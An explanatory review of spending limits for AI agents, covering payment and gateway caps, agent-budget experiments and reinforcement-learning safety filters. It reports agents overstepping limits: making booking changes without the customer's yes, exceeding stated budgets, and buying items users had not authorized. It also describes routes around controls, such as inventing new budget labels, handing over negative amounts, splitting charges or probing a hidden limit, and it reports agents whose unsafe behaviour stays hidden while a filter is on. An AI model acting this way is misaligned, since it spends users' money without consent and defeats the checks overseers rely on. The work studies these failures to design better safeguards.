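Some settings with names like "budget" send email alerts but never stop a payment. A balance check is easier to mistake for a limit. The Fireblocks payment agent can check that its account holds enough money before it pays. Fireblocks warns that this "is not a spending limit", because the agent will pay whatever the merchant quotes if the account has the money, unless a separate policy rule forbids it. The balance caps the total loss only until somebody refills the account. If a company tops up an account to $200 every week, an agent can spend about $10,400 in a year. Fireblocks therefore recommends keeping balances small and setting rules on the size of each payment and on total spending per hour or day.

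Ye and Tan conclude that an outside monitor can fully enforce limits on the number of calls or iterations, which it can count in advance, but can only approximately enforce a ceiling on cost, because the token cost of a model call is known only after the call.

Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a service that sits between a customer's programs and model providers and blocks new requests once recorded spending reaches the budget. It records the cost of each request only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. Suppose the budget is $10, recorded spending is $9.90, and an agent sends fifty requests at once that cost 40 cents each. All fifty pass the check, and the total reaches $29.90. If the customer also allowed no more than five requests at a time, the total would stop at $11.90. Cloudflare also says that its recorded costs are estimates and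 refers customers to their providers for exact bills.

Cloudflare can give each agent its own budget, based on a label in the request. If the agent's own code writes that label, the agent can get a new budget by making up a new label. Customers can prevent this by using Cloudflare's login service, which lets the gateway add a verified user ID.

Dakota, a payments provider, guards against a similar problem that arises when each payee has its own budget. An agent that may pay three suppliers up to $100 each can spend $300 in total. Adding a fourth supplier with the same limit raises the total to $400, although no existing limit has changed. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either money or the number of payments, before a customer can add a payee. It also requires one before a customer can replace a payee, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

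An authorization may cap the amount but leave the payee and the end date open. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who approves a payment of up to $25 to a coffee merchant by Friday. The buyer's crypto wallet can display these details correctly and still sign a standing allowance, for which Friday is only the submission deadline. Whoever controls the merchant's key can then move the $25 at any later time, to any address. According to the paper, an authorization matches what such a buyer approved only if it fixes who receives the money, how much they can receive in total and when the money can move. In the paper's tests, 265 of 1,680 faulty authorizations passed both a check of the displayed details and an address allowlist. The researchers generated these authorizations themselves, so the share does not measure how common the fault is in practice.

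Ordinary programming errors can defeat a budget too. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, reports two such errors in a software library that restricts what language-model agents can do. The library lets one agent hand part of its budget to another, and version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. An agent with $100 could therefore hand over −$50 and be left with

*100 − (−50) = $150*

The code that ran the agents also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both errors. The library still has no list of model prices, so the customer's application has to report each dollar cost. If it reports nothing, the dollar budget never shrinks. Token budgets are more reliable because the library counts tokens itself and limits the length of each response to the tokens that remain.

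### A cap on the wrong quantity

A cap may work as intended and still measure the wrong thing. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a replacement recipient for each payment but will allow at most one replacement. The payer later decides that the 12 units should go to the replacement recipient, but the payment system has no reliable way to learn this in time.

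One option is to cap the total amount that goes to replacement recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units to allow the correct payment, but 12 units is also enough to replace the recipients of all three smaller payments. In the worst case, the agent sends the large payment to the original recipient and the three small ones to replacements, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. Each of these payments has an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature.

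Allowing only one replacement, of any size, reduces the worst case to 16 units. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule that allows every plan the payer approved can do better unless the system knows which plan is current. The improvement was smaller on the larger sets of payments they tested, at about 3% to 17%. Still, counting replacements is no harder than adding up their value, and it reflects what the payer decided.

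### Hard caps by default

Cloud computing companies began to offer real spending cut-offs in 2026. Willison reports that Google Cloud introduced monthly caps for specific services in July. AWS followed in September with a monthly limit that pauses a project once its spending reaches it, although the feature was still available only to a limited number of customers.

In both cases, the customer has to set the cap. Willison argues that it should be on by default, with a clearly worded checkbox for customers who want to remove it and accept responsibility for later charges. Willison would also like agents to recommend providers with hard caps and to warn inexperienced developers about services without them.

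Businesses may object that a cut-off breaks a working service. Suppose an online shop makes $1,000 in sales a day, and a busy period uses up its hosting budget ten days before the end of the month. Pausing the site until then would lose the shop $10,000 in sales to avoid perhaps a few hundred dollars in hosting charges. A hobby project would lose almost nothing from the same pause, and its owner might be unable to pay a runaway bill. A spending cap would stop both services, because it responds only to the bill, which can be the same for a rush of customers and a program stuck in a loop.

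The objection is a good reason to let customers remove a cap, but a weaker reason to leave it off by default. A shop owner knows they could lose sales and can tick Willison's checkbox to remove the cap, but a hobbyist who has never thought about spending limits is unlikely to look for one.

Cloudflare lets customers send requests to a cheaper model, instead of refusing them, when the budget for one model runs out. This is a sensible way to keep a chatbot online, but it is riskier for an agent that can make payments or delete files, because a less capable model may then make decisions with the same permissions. Spending also continues, at a lower rate, unless the cheaper model has its own limit.

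### Judgment inside the limit

Ye and Tan try to bring more of the task under explicit control with an "agent contract" that specifies the inputs, required output, permitted skills, resource budgets, time allowed, success criteria and stopping conditions. Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the criteria it meets total at least a set threshold.

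The runner might give a weight of 0.5 to the right size, 0.3 to delivery by Friday and 0.2 to good reviews, with a threshold of 0.8. A pair in the right size that arrives on Friday would pass even if all its reviews were bad. The contract also records success separately from a broken limit, an expired deadline or a cancellation. This is better than a payment log that shows only whether the money went through, but the criteria still have to be measurable.

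Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec* try to shape how the model makes the remaining choices. By itself, OpenAI's rule on staying within an agreed scope would make the runner's agent ask about a $180 pair, but not about a poor choice at $149.

Sikaroudi tested how well models follow a rule in their instructions when a user resists it. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, the agent had to obtain an explicit "yes" before it changed a booking. Simulated customers answered the first request for confirmation with a complaint such as "just do it and stop asking," and would say yes only if the agent asked again. Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With cooperative customers, Haiku followed the rule in every task.

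Sikaroudi then used the Concordat library to withhold the booking tools until the customer's latest message contained a yes. Neither model made any unconfirmed changes, but the design guaranteed this result because the same test for "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one," so passing it did not establish that the customer had consented to the change.

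The standard success measure missed many of the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change received full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

Under the hard limit, the agents also had to decide what to do when they could not proceed. Haiku completed 105 of 128 runs with the limit and 112 without it. In 13 runs only the unrestricted agent succeeded, and in 11 of these the restricted agent had transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals. In response, Sikaroudi added three sentences to the agent's instructions, telling it to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. With these instructions, GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 tasks with the limit and 20 without it. The difference in task success was not statistically significant for either model. Because Sikaroudi changed the model and the instructions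 at the same time, the results cannot show how much the extra instructions helped.

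## Experiments: language-model agents working under a budget

Software that enforces an agent's budget often comes with a sentence telling the agent about it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the enforcement and the sentence separately.

The experiment covered 5,835 runs with two open models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Each run started with a short, faulty Python program. The model submitted a complete revised version and was told how many hidden tests the program had passed, but not which ones. It had up to ten attempts.

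The main comparison used the larger model on 136 programs, with four runs per program in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and the software blocked any call that might push the total over the cap.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap, no extra sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Announced cap, no enforcement | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
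| Enforced cap, no extra sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Enforced cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Enforced cap, announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

### What the cap cost

Enforcing the cap lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut tokens per solved task by 91%. That average is a poor guide to whether to raise the cap, because it doesn't show how many tokens each extra solved task takes. Without the cap, the agent solved 109 more tasks and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 per extra task. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each extra working program would cost about five cents.

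All 253 failed runs under the silent cap ended because the budget ran out. Without a cap, only 144 runs failed. Assuming the cap never turned a failure into a success, about 109 of the 253 runs (43%) would have succeeded with more tokens, and the rest would have failed anyway. A log of budget stops doesn't show which runs would have succeeded.

The agent was no better at stopping itself. Without a cap, 136 runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Announcing a cap without enforcing it changed little. The agent was told it had 1,532 tokens and used 9,281 on average, about six times as many. But the setup gave the model no simple way to give up.

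### Why the experiment needed a placebo

Under the enforced cap, agents that knew their budget solved 57.9% of tasks, and agents that didn't know it solved 53.5%, a difference of 4.4 points (0.7 to 8.1). A comparison of only these two groups would suggest that agents plan better when they know their budget.

But adding any sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves. Nabi and colleagues therefore gave another group a placebo sentence of similar length, which described the task as one item in a batch of automated repair evaluations. This group solved 60.7%, 7.2 points more than the silent group. Announcing the budget changed the share solved by −2.8 points relative to the placebo (interval −6.2 to +0.7), so the apparent benefit of knowing the budget was no larger than that of reading an unrelated sentence.

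Neither a tighter cap nor other versions of the announcement did better. With the tighter cap, the difference from the placebo was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2). A running count of the remaining tokens gave 58.0%, against 58.7% for a neutral line in the same place. Three alternative wordings gave between 54.3% and 58.7%. In a smaller set of programs, the announcement had seemed to add 7.4 points under the tightest cap, but that gain disappeared in the larger test.

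The experiment used only one placebo sentence for the main comparison, which is a weakness. If that sentence's mention of an evaluation made the model more careful, the placebo group did unusually well, and the −2.8 points understate the value of knowing the budget. Ruling this out would require testing several unrelated placebo sentences.

The results also come from small models on short tasks. The smaller model solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap. Renaming the functions in the programs lowered the larger model's success rate without a cap from 77.2% to 59.8%, so its scores depended partly on familiar material. The cap still reduced success after the renaming.

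More importantly, the task gave the model few ways to use information about its budget. Every attempt had to contain a whole program, and two attempts used up the budget. An agent working on a large codebase has more choices, such as reading another file, running a test or handing work to a cheaper model, and knowing its budget could help it choose. Models also have trouble counting tokens, so a limit of twenty tool calls would be easier to plan around. Tight caps will probably prevent some successes in other settings too, but the 20-point drop and the lack of any benefit from disclosing the budget may not carry over to stronger agents.

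### Asking the agent when to stop

A fixed cap stops promising runs as well as hopeless ones. An agent that could tell them apart would be better at deciding when to stop, so *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents forecast their own spending. It used five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for facts, repairing real software and managing a warehouse.

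Each model first did a task with no budget while the researchers recorded the resources used at every step. They then replayed the run to the same model. At each step, they told it how much it had used so far and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. Asking afterwards kept the resources used for answering separate from those used for the task.

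When the run went on to succeed, a range earned points only if it contained the true remaining cost, and a narrow range earned more:

*score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost*

The minimum score was zero. For example, if 6,000 tokens remained, a range of 5,000 to 7,000 scored 0.67, while a range of 3,000 to 5,000 scored zero because it was too optimistic.

Every model made more optimistic misses than pessimistic ones on every task. An agent asked how large its budget should be will therefore tend to give too low a figure, and a cap set at that figure will stop runs that needed only a little more.

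Models that solved more tasks did not always forecast their costs better. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 71.9% of the software problems, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant fixed 57.8%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time. Newer models may forecast better, but solving more tasks is not enough evidence that they do.

The models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the shift toward judging it infeasible came in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

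Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a program had ended each run at the first answer of "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms on successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
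| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The last column counts individual answers, not whole runs. Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

These savings are surprisingly large for models that detect failure so late, probably in part because a single "impossible" answer ends the run. If a model answered "impossible" one time in five, independently at each step, the rule would stop about two thirds of runs within five steps. Most of the savings came from the warehouse and software tasks. The search tasks ended so quickly that early stopping saved almost nothing.

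About half of the failed runs (544 of 1,094) never produced an alarm. Leaving the decision to stop entirely to the agent would therefore waste a lot of money, but its alarms are still useful. An outside program could query the agent at intervals and stop the run on an alarm, with a hard cap for runs that never raise one. The reported savings exclude the cost of these queries, which would matter most on short tasks.

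Continuing with a hopeless task looks more like a lack of skill than misalignment, and training can reduce it. After fine-tuning on the box-pushing puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 25.5% to about 90% at predicting whether it could finish. Its predicted cost ranges improved less, containing the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. In tests with other small models, most of the benefit disappeared when the task changed.

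### Spending more when the budget is larger

In theory, an agent that cares only about quality spends as much as it is allowed, and a well-meaning agent may take a generous cap as a hint about how much to spend. The cleanest test of this is to keep the task the same and change only the stated budget.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, did this with questions that agents could research using tools with posted prices. A local search cost 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep-research agent 260. For 72 of the questions, a cheap search and a quick read were enough. Three models tried these questions under three budgets:

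| Model | Average spending, budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more as the budget grew, although the questions were no harder. Between the smallest and largest budgets, each extra unit of budget raised spending by 0.14 to 0.34 units. Economists calculate the same ratio for borrowers whose credit limits rise. Even Gemini, which spent the most, used only about half of the largest budget on average.

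The models did not spend the extra money where it was useful, a point Wu and colleagues summarize as "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning." Gemini used deep research on 1.4% of these easy questions under the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% under the largest. GPT-5.4 faced a separate set of 115 questions that did require deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units. It never used the tool with a budget of 202, used it once with 370, and used it three times with 644.

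GPT-5.4 also had the lowest average cost of the three models across the full benchmark but the highest cost per success, because it usually stopped or answered too early. A report that showed only spending would make it look economical. The researchers ran each question only once at each budget, so small differences may be noise, but the steady rise in all three models is less likely to be.

Budgets affect bargaining too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer received the retail price and instructions to pay as little as possible within its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% below the seller's estimated cost to 20% above the retail price.

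Buyers with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy within budget without a discount. But buyers whose budget was at least the retail price also tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as they could afford it. More worryingly, some buyers with the largest budget paid more than the retail price, often after they revealed their budget and the seller raised its offer to match.

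Some buyers also broke their budgets, which the prompt stated but no software enforced. The violation rate ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. Every violation happened when the budget was below the retail price. Most of the stronger models never paid above retail, so overpaying may be a smaller problem now than it was in 2025.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *ComboShoppingBench* that models tended to spend too little. They asked 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, to assemble 291 baskets of goods that belonged together, such as a phone and its accessories. Each request stated the budget in one of three ways. A shopper who had about 300 yuan in mind might tell the agent to spend no more than 350, between 250 and 350, or around 300.

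The agents met 85% of the caps and 87% of the ranges, but only 49% of the approximate targets. In 36% of the requests with an approximate target, they spent less than the benchmark allowed. The benchmark accepted the same range whether the request gave both limits or just the target, so the agents could evidently find suitable baskets when they knew the lower limit. They seem to have treated "around 300" as a maximum. The requests also asked them to make the best use of coupons, which may have encouraged them to look for a low total.

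Some of the low totals may not have been mistakes. Li and colleagues set the permitted range at about 15% either side of the target after surveying 35 people about which amounts counted as "about" the stated figure. They did not ask them whether they would mind paying less. A shopper who expected to pay 300 yuan may be happy to pay 240 for the same quality, or annoyed to receive lower-quality goods.

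A fourth experiment kept the product the same and changed its price. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, told 16 models the most a shopper wanted to pay for a type of product. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought an otherwise good item 91% to 99% of the time at every tested price from 12% to 90% of the maximum. At 120% of the maximum, they bought it 0.4% of the time. They bought less often as the price approached the maximum only when their instructions were cautious.

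### How these results can all be true

The budget affected a different decision in each task. The research agents could buy optional work, and they bought more of it when the budget was larger. The bargaining agents had to decide when to stop haggling, and an offer within budget gave them a reason to stop. The basket-building agents were looking for a good price, which lowered their spending. In the last experiment, the models could only accept the item, decline it, or ask the shopper, and they used the stated maximum as the cutoff.

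The experiments suggest that a larger stated budget can raise spending when the agent decides how much work to do or how hard to bargain, but usually by less than the increase in the budget, and that agents don't generally spend up to their limits.

Only Nabi and colleagues enforced their budgets. If the other researchers had turned the same figures into hard caps, some of their results would have changed:

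| Experiment | What a hard cap would change | What it would leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Spending above the 90-unit budget on easy questions | Extra spending under the larger budgets |
| Zhu and colleagues | Deals above the buyer's budget | Weak bargaining, and payments above retail but within budget |
| Li and colleagues | Baskets that cost more than the maximum | Spending too little on "around 300" |
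| Shimizu and colleagues | Almost nothing, since the models already stayed below the maximum | Nearly every purchase below it |

Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 at retail and the buyer's agent has a budget of $1,200. If the agent reveals its budget and agrees to pay $1,150, a hard cap at the budget allows the payment. A cap of $1,000 would stop it, but the user would have to know the retail price and believe that nobody should pay more to set it there.

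### Whether to tell the agent its limit

PolicyLayer's *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits* argues that an agent that knows it has a daily limit of £50,000 will treat the money as a budget to use, and may split a refused £600 charge into two of £300. Like AWS, PolicyLayer also warns that hostile text can override a limit in the prompt. The company sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, so it has a commercial interest in the question. For these reasons, its gateway refuses excessive charges without revealing the limit.

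Hostile text is a reason to enforce the spending limit outside the agent. An outside check works whether or not the agent knows the limit, so hostile text doesn't justify hiding it. A running total also works either way, and would catch the two charges of £300.

An agent may work out a secret spending limit by trial and error. If it fails to charge £600 and then £550 but succeeds at £500, it knows the limit is between £500 and £550.

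PolicyLayer gives no data for its claim that a known limit becomes a target. The research questions and the negotiations provide some support for it, but the basket experiment suggests the opposite. In the coding experiment, announcing an enforced cap brought no detectable benefit and possibly a small loss. That weakens the case for telling a coding agent its token budget, but it doesn't show that knowing the budget led the agent to game it. The cap counted all tokens in the run, so the agent could not have got around it by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

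A better argument for keeping the cap secret is that the size of a refused request can help reveal a bias only if the agent doesn't know the cap, as in the office-supplies example. The 16 shopping models knew the maximum and almost never tried to exceed it, so a log of their refused purchases would have been nearly empty, regardless of what they would have bought without the limit.

An agent can't plan around a cap that is hidden from it. A shopping agent that doesn't know about a $150 cap may spend an hour comparing $200 shoes. Nobody has tested how often this happens with an enforced purchase cap, and the coding experiment is weak evidence because its agents had so little to plan.

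A buyer's agent has little to gain from telling a seller its maximum, and the negotiations show what it can lose. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether an agent can keep its maximum secret. A buyer agent discussed headphones with a seller agent, and a third agent read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

In one condition, the buyer had a confidential budget between $50 and $500, and only that number changed between prompts. Each extra $100 of budget raised the estimate by just $21. In the other, the buyer had only a description of its customer, such as a graduate student with little money or a serious audiophile. There, each extra $100 the customer was supposed to be willing to pay raised the estimate by about $100. Removing personal details from the conversation hardly helped, because the buyer's questions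 and comparisons still revealed what kind of customer it had.

A description of a budget can reveal more than a number, but it can also guide the agent better. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested this with models that chose products from pictures of shop shelves. It reports that, with no budget in the prompt, the models read the price on at least 99% of shelves but based their choices on the product rather than the price. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% higher price lowered the chance of a purchase by about 2.3% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 2.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The average across published studies of human shoppers is 2.6%.

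By contrast, the 16 models that had an exact maximum largely ignored price differences below it. If the runner wants value for money, telling her agent so may do more for an ordinary purchase than telling it about the $150 cap. She can give the agent her preference, or a target price, and let the payment service enforce the cap. If she also wants it to spend at least a certain amount, she needs to say that too, because an agent told to spend "around $120" may buy an $80 pair.

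### Purchases the user would not have approved

None of the experiments on budgets measured whether a purchase within the limit was the one the user would have made. Shimizu and colleagues came closest by asking 15 people to imagine themselves as the shopper in each case and choose the most they would let the agent do: nothing, ask first, or buy without asking.

The most favourable cases involved a suitable, returnable product with good information and a normal price within the shopper's maximum. Even then, 37 of 63 judgments were against an automatic purchase. In 33 of these, the person wanted the agent to ask first, and in the other 4, the person did not want the item.

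The models bought far more freely. When a person had not authorized an automatic purchase, the models bought the item anyway in 39% of cases (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 87% of cases (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B). They also bought 89% of the items that the prompt described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. A price cap would not have blocked these purchases, because the prices were normal.

Lowering the cap would be a crude remedy because the 15 people disagreed about when an agent should buy, and their concerns included missing product information and whether they could return the item. Shimizu and colleagues instead added a short set of rules for each person to the prompt, such as asking before buying anything non-returnable. This lowered the share of unauthorized purchases for every model, to between 11% and 48%. The researchers derived the rules from the same judgments they used for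 scoring, so the improvement shows that models can follow such rules, but not that the rules would work equally well on new purchases.

The models' instructions also contributed to the gap. They stated that the shopper did not want interruptions unless necessary and that only recommending a product would leave the job unfinished. The 15 people were playing a role with no money at stake. Two of them were among the researchers, but excluding those two did not change the main patterns. Each case also concerned a single product, so the experiment can show that a shopper would have wanted the agent to ask before buying a $149 pair of shoes, but not that she would have chosen a $95 pair instead.

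A more direct test would randomly assign real shoppers' agents an enforced cap of $110, $150 or $250 and keep everything else the same. The shoppers would then choose from the same products without seeing what their agent chose. If the agents spent more under the $250 cap but the shoppers preferred the cheaper shoes, the extra spending would be a loss that the cap allowed. If the shoppers also chose the more expensive shoes, the lower caps would have been too tight. Researchers could also record how carefully people checked their agent's purchases under each cap, to test whether caps give false assurance, which none of these experiments addresses.

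## Experiments: the same agent with the limit on and off

The most direct way to find out what an agent would buy without a spending limit is to run it on the same tasks with the limit on and off. An agent that spends $149 under a $150 cap might have spent more without the cap, or it might not have. If the agent behaves well both times, its good record doesn't depend on the limit. If it behaves well only with the limit on, anyone who saw only those runs would have judged the agent too favorably.

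Sikaroudi's airline test had this form, but most such experiments come from robotics and spaceflight, where an agent can crash a simulated machine thousands of times without damaging a real one.

A gap between the limit-on and limit-off conditions could mean that the agent is misaligned or just that it lacks skill. Distinguishing between the two requires further comparisons, such as training similar agents under different scoring rules.

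### How a safety filter works

To decide whether a command is safe, a filter has to predict its effects beyond the next moment. A car five metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a state viable only if some way of acting from there is very likely to avoid failure for a set time. The filter is meant to keep the machine in viable states.

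One type of filter does this by switching to a backup controller, which is usually worse at the task but safe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used such a filter on a pendulum that a motor has to keep within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright:

1. The main controller proposes a force.
2. The filter simulates its effect one step ahead, which is a twentieth of a second. If the pendulum would lean too far, the backup controller takes over.
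3. Otherwise, the filter simulates up to 100 further steps with the backup controller in charge. If the pendulum would still lean too far at some point, the backup controller takes over now, while it can still recover.
4. If the simulated pendulum stays within bounds, the proposed force goes through unchanged.

The other type of filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. For a robot near an obstacle, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a rule that amounts to

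*speed towards the obstacle ≤ α × distance to the obstacle*

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot two metres from a wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. A command to approach at 1.5 becomes a command to approach at 1, and any sideways movement stays as it was. Half a metre from the wall, the maximum is 0.25.

The filter replaces a dangerous command with a workable one, whereas a spending cap would only block it. The machine can therefore complete its task even when its controller keeps proposing dangerous commands. This affects what an agent learns if the filter is on during training.

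### 880 agents, with and without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that train with a filter come to depend on it. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and a program adjusts it to favour those that score well. They trained ten agents for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and scoring rule, or 880 agents in total. The ten agents in each combination differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. The researchers then tested every trained agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

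In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another one and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

*maximum speed = 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance*

This allows about 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres.

The clearest result came from a two-dimensional version of this task, with a filter that switched to a backup controller. Agents trained with the filter docked successfully in 92% of tests with it and 34% without it. Another group, which lost points in training whenever the filter intervened, docked in 73% of tests with it and 46% without it. The penalty reduced the drop in success without the filter from 58 percentage points to 27, though partly because these agents did worse with the filter on.

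The researchers tried four filters on this task. Two found the safe region from a formula and two by simulation, and each pair had one filter of either type. All the agents in this table used the same learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization:

| Filter | No penalty: docked with filter | No penalty: without | Penalty: docked with filter | Penalty: without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula, backup controller | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
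| Simulation, backup controller | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Formula, smallest correction | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Simulation, smallest correction | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

Agents that trained with the first filter seem able to dock without it, even the unpenalized ones. But the filter was also meant to enforce a speed limit. With the filter off, the unpenalized agents broke that limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, while the penalized agents broke it on about one step in 703. A test that recorded only whether the spacecraft docked would have missed this difference.

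On other tasks, agents showed little or no dependence on the filter. With this learning algorithm, pendulum agents kept the pendulum up in every test, with or without the filter and whether or not training had included a penalty. In three-dimensional docking, which used the filter from the second row of the table, penalized agents docked in 89% of tests with the filter and 92% without it. Unpenalized agents docked in 50% and 44%. Their gap is small because they docked poorly even with the filter, so a small gap is a good sign only if the agent also performs well.

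Some agents came to depend on the filter while others trained under identical settings did not, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed made the difference. Four control groups of ten agents trained for two-dimensional docking with neither a filter nor a penalty, apparently by the same recipe, and docked without a filter in 20% to 47% of tests. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two groups may therefore be due to chance, but drops of 58 to 77 points in the same agents are much harder to explain that way. A developer who has trained only one agent needs to test that agent, because the average for its type may be a poor guide.

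### Why an agent can come to rely on the filter

In training without a penalty, the program stores the command the agent proposed with the score that followed. Suppose an agent proposes full thrust towards the target, the filter brakes, and the spacecraft docks and earns its point. The stored data then link full thrust with success. A gentle approach would have earned the same point, so the score gives the agent no reason to learn one.

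Deducting points for interventions breaks the tie. In the docking tasks, the deduction was only 0.001 points per step and docking earned one point, so a hundred interventions cancelled a tenth of the reward for docking. A larger deduction might have reduced the dependence further, but Hamilton and colleagues left that question for later work.

The researchers also tried storing the filter's command instead of the agent's, so that the agent would learn from what the machine had done. This worked badly with Proximal Policy Optimization. Pendulum agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it, and docking agents almost never docked. The researchers suspect that frequent interventions near the boundary kept these agents from exploring other options.

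Agents that had trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also showed a large gap, docking in 73% of tests when the researchers added the simulation-based backup filter and in 27% without it. Hamilton and colleagues use "dependence" only for agents that trained with a filter, but someone who saw only the filtered runs would be equally mistaken about how either group behaves without one. In this task, the filter concealed unsafe behaviour that seems to have come mainly from a scoring rule that ignored the speed limit.

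Another group of agents trained without a filter but lost points for breaking the speed limit. They docked in 91% of tests with the filter and 93% without it. The same kind of network, trained with the same algorithm, could therefore learn to dock safely without the filter, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the other groups' failures. Training rewarded something different from what the engineers wanted, which is the closest these experiments come to misalignment.

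### Training with filters since 2025

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They measured its success rate in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
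| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent that had never had one. A likely reason is that it never hit anything in training, so it never learned to avoid collisions itself. If so, the effect is stronger than in the docking study, because here the filter made the agent's own behaviour worse as well as hiding it. But Yang and colleagues report a single success rate for each method and don't report how much it varies between training runs. Given Hamilton and colleagues' experience with random seeds, a 13-point difference is weak evidence.

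The benefit of the penalty is much clearer. The penalty applied both when a proposed command broke the filter's rule and when the command was far from the corrected one. The combined method kept training free of collisions and still produced an agent that rarely needed its filter. Yang and colleagues then used the method to train a humanoid robot and ran it without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited onboard computing make a filter hard to run on one. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operators commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. A robot trained without the method caught its feet on those stairs.

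An agent can also improve without an explicit penalty for interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a controller for a drifting car. At first, the filter heavily changed the controller's steering plans, but the car still strayed so far from its path that the run ended early. Later, the controller proposed smoother paths and the filter made fewer corrections. Since the filter couldn't correct every bad plan, the controller probably had an incentive to propose better ones. Fewer interventions are encouraging, but they don't show how the car would drive with the filter off.

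The latest work mostly keeps the filter on permanently. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering an area that represents a person. One neural network proposes movements and is rewarded only for the task. A second network, the filter, learns to change those proposals as little as safety allows. In simulation, the robot stayed out of the area in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.37% for a separate controller trained without a filter, and kept 97% of that controller's score. When the researchers also pushed the robot at the start of each run, 85.45% of runs were safe with FAITH and 21.53% with the unfiltered controller.

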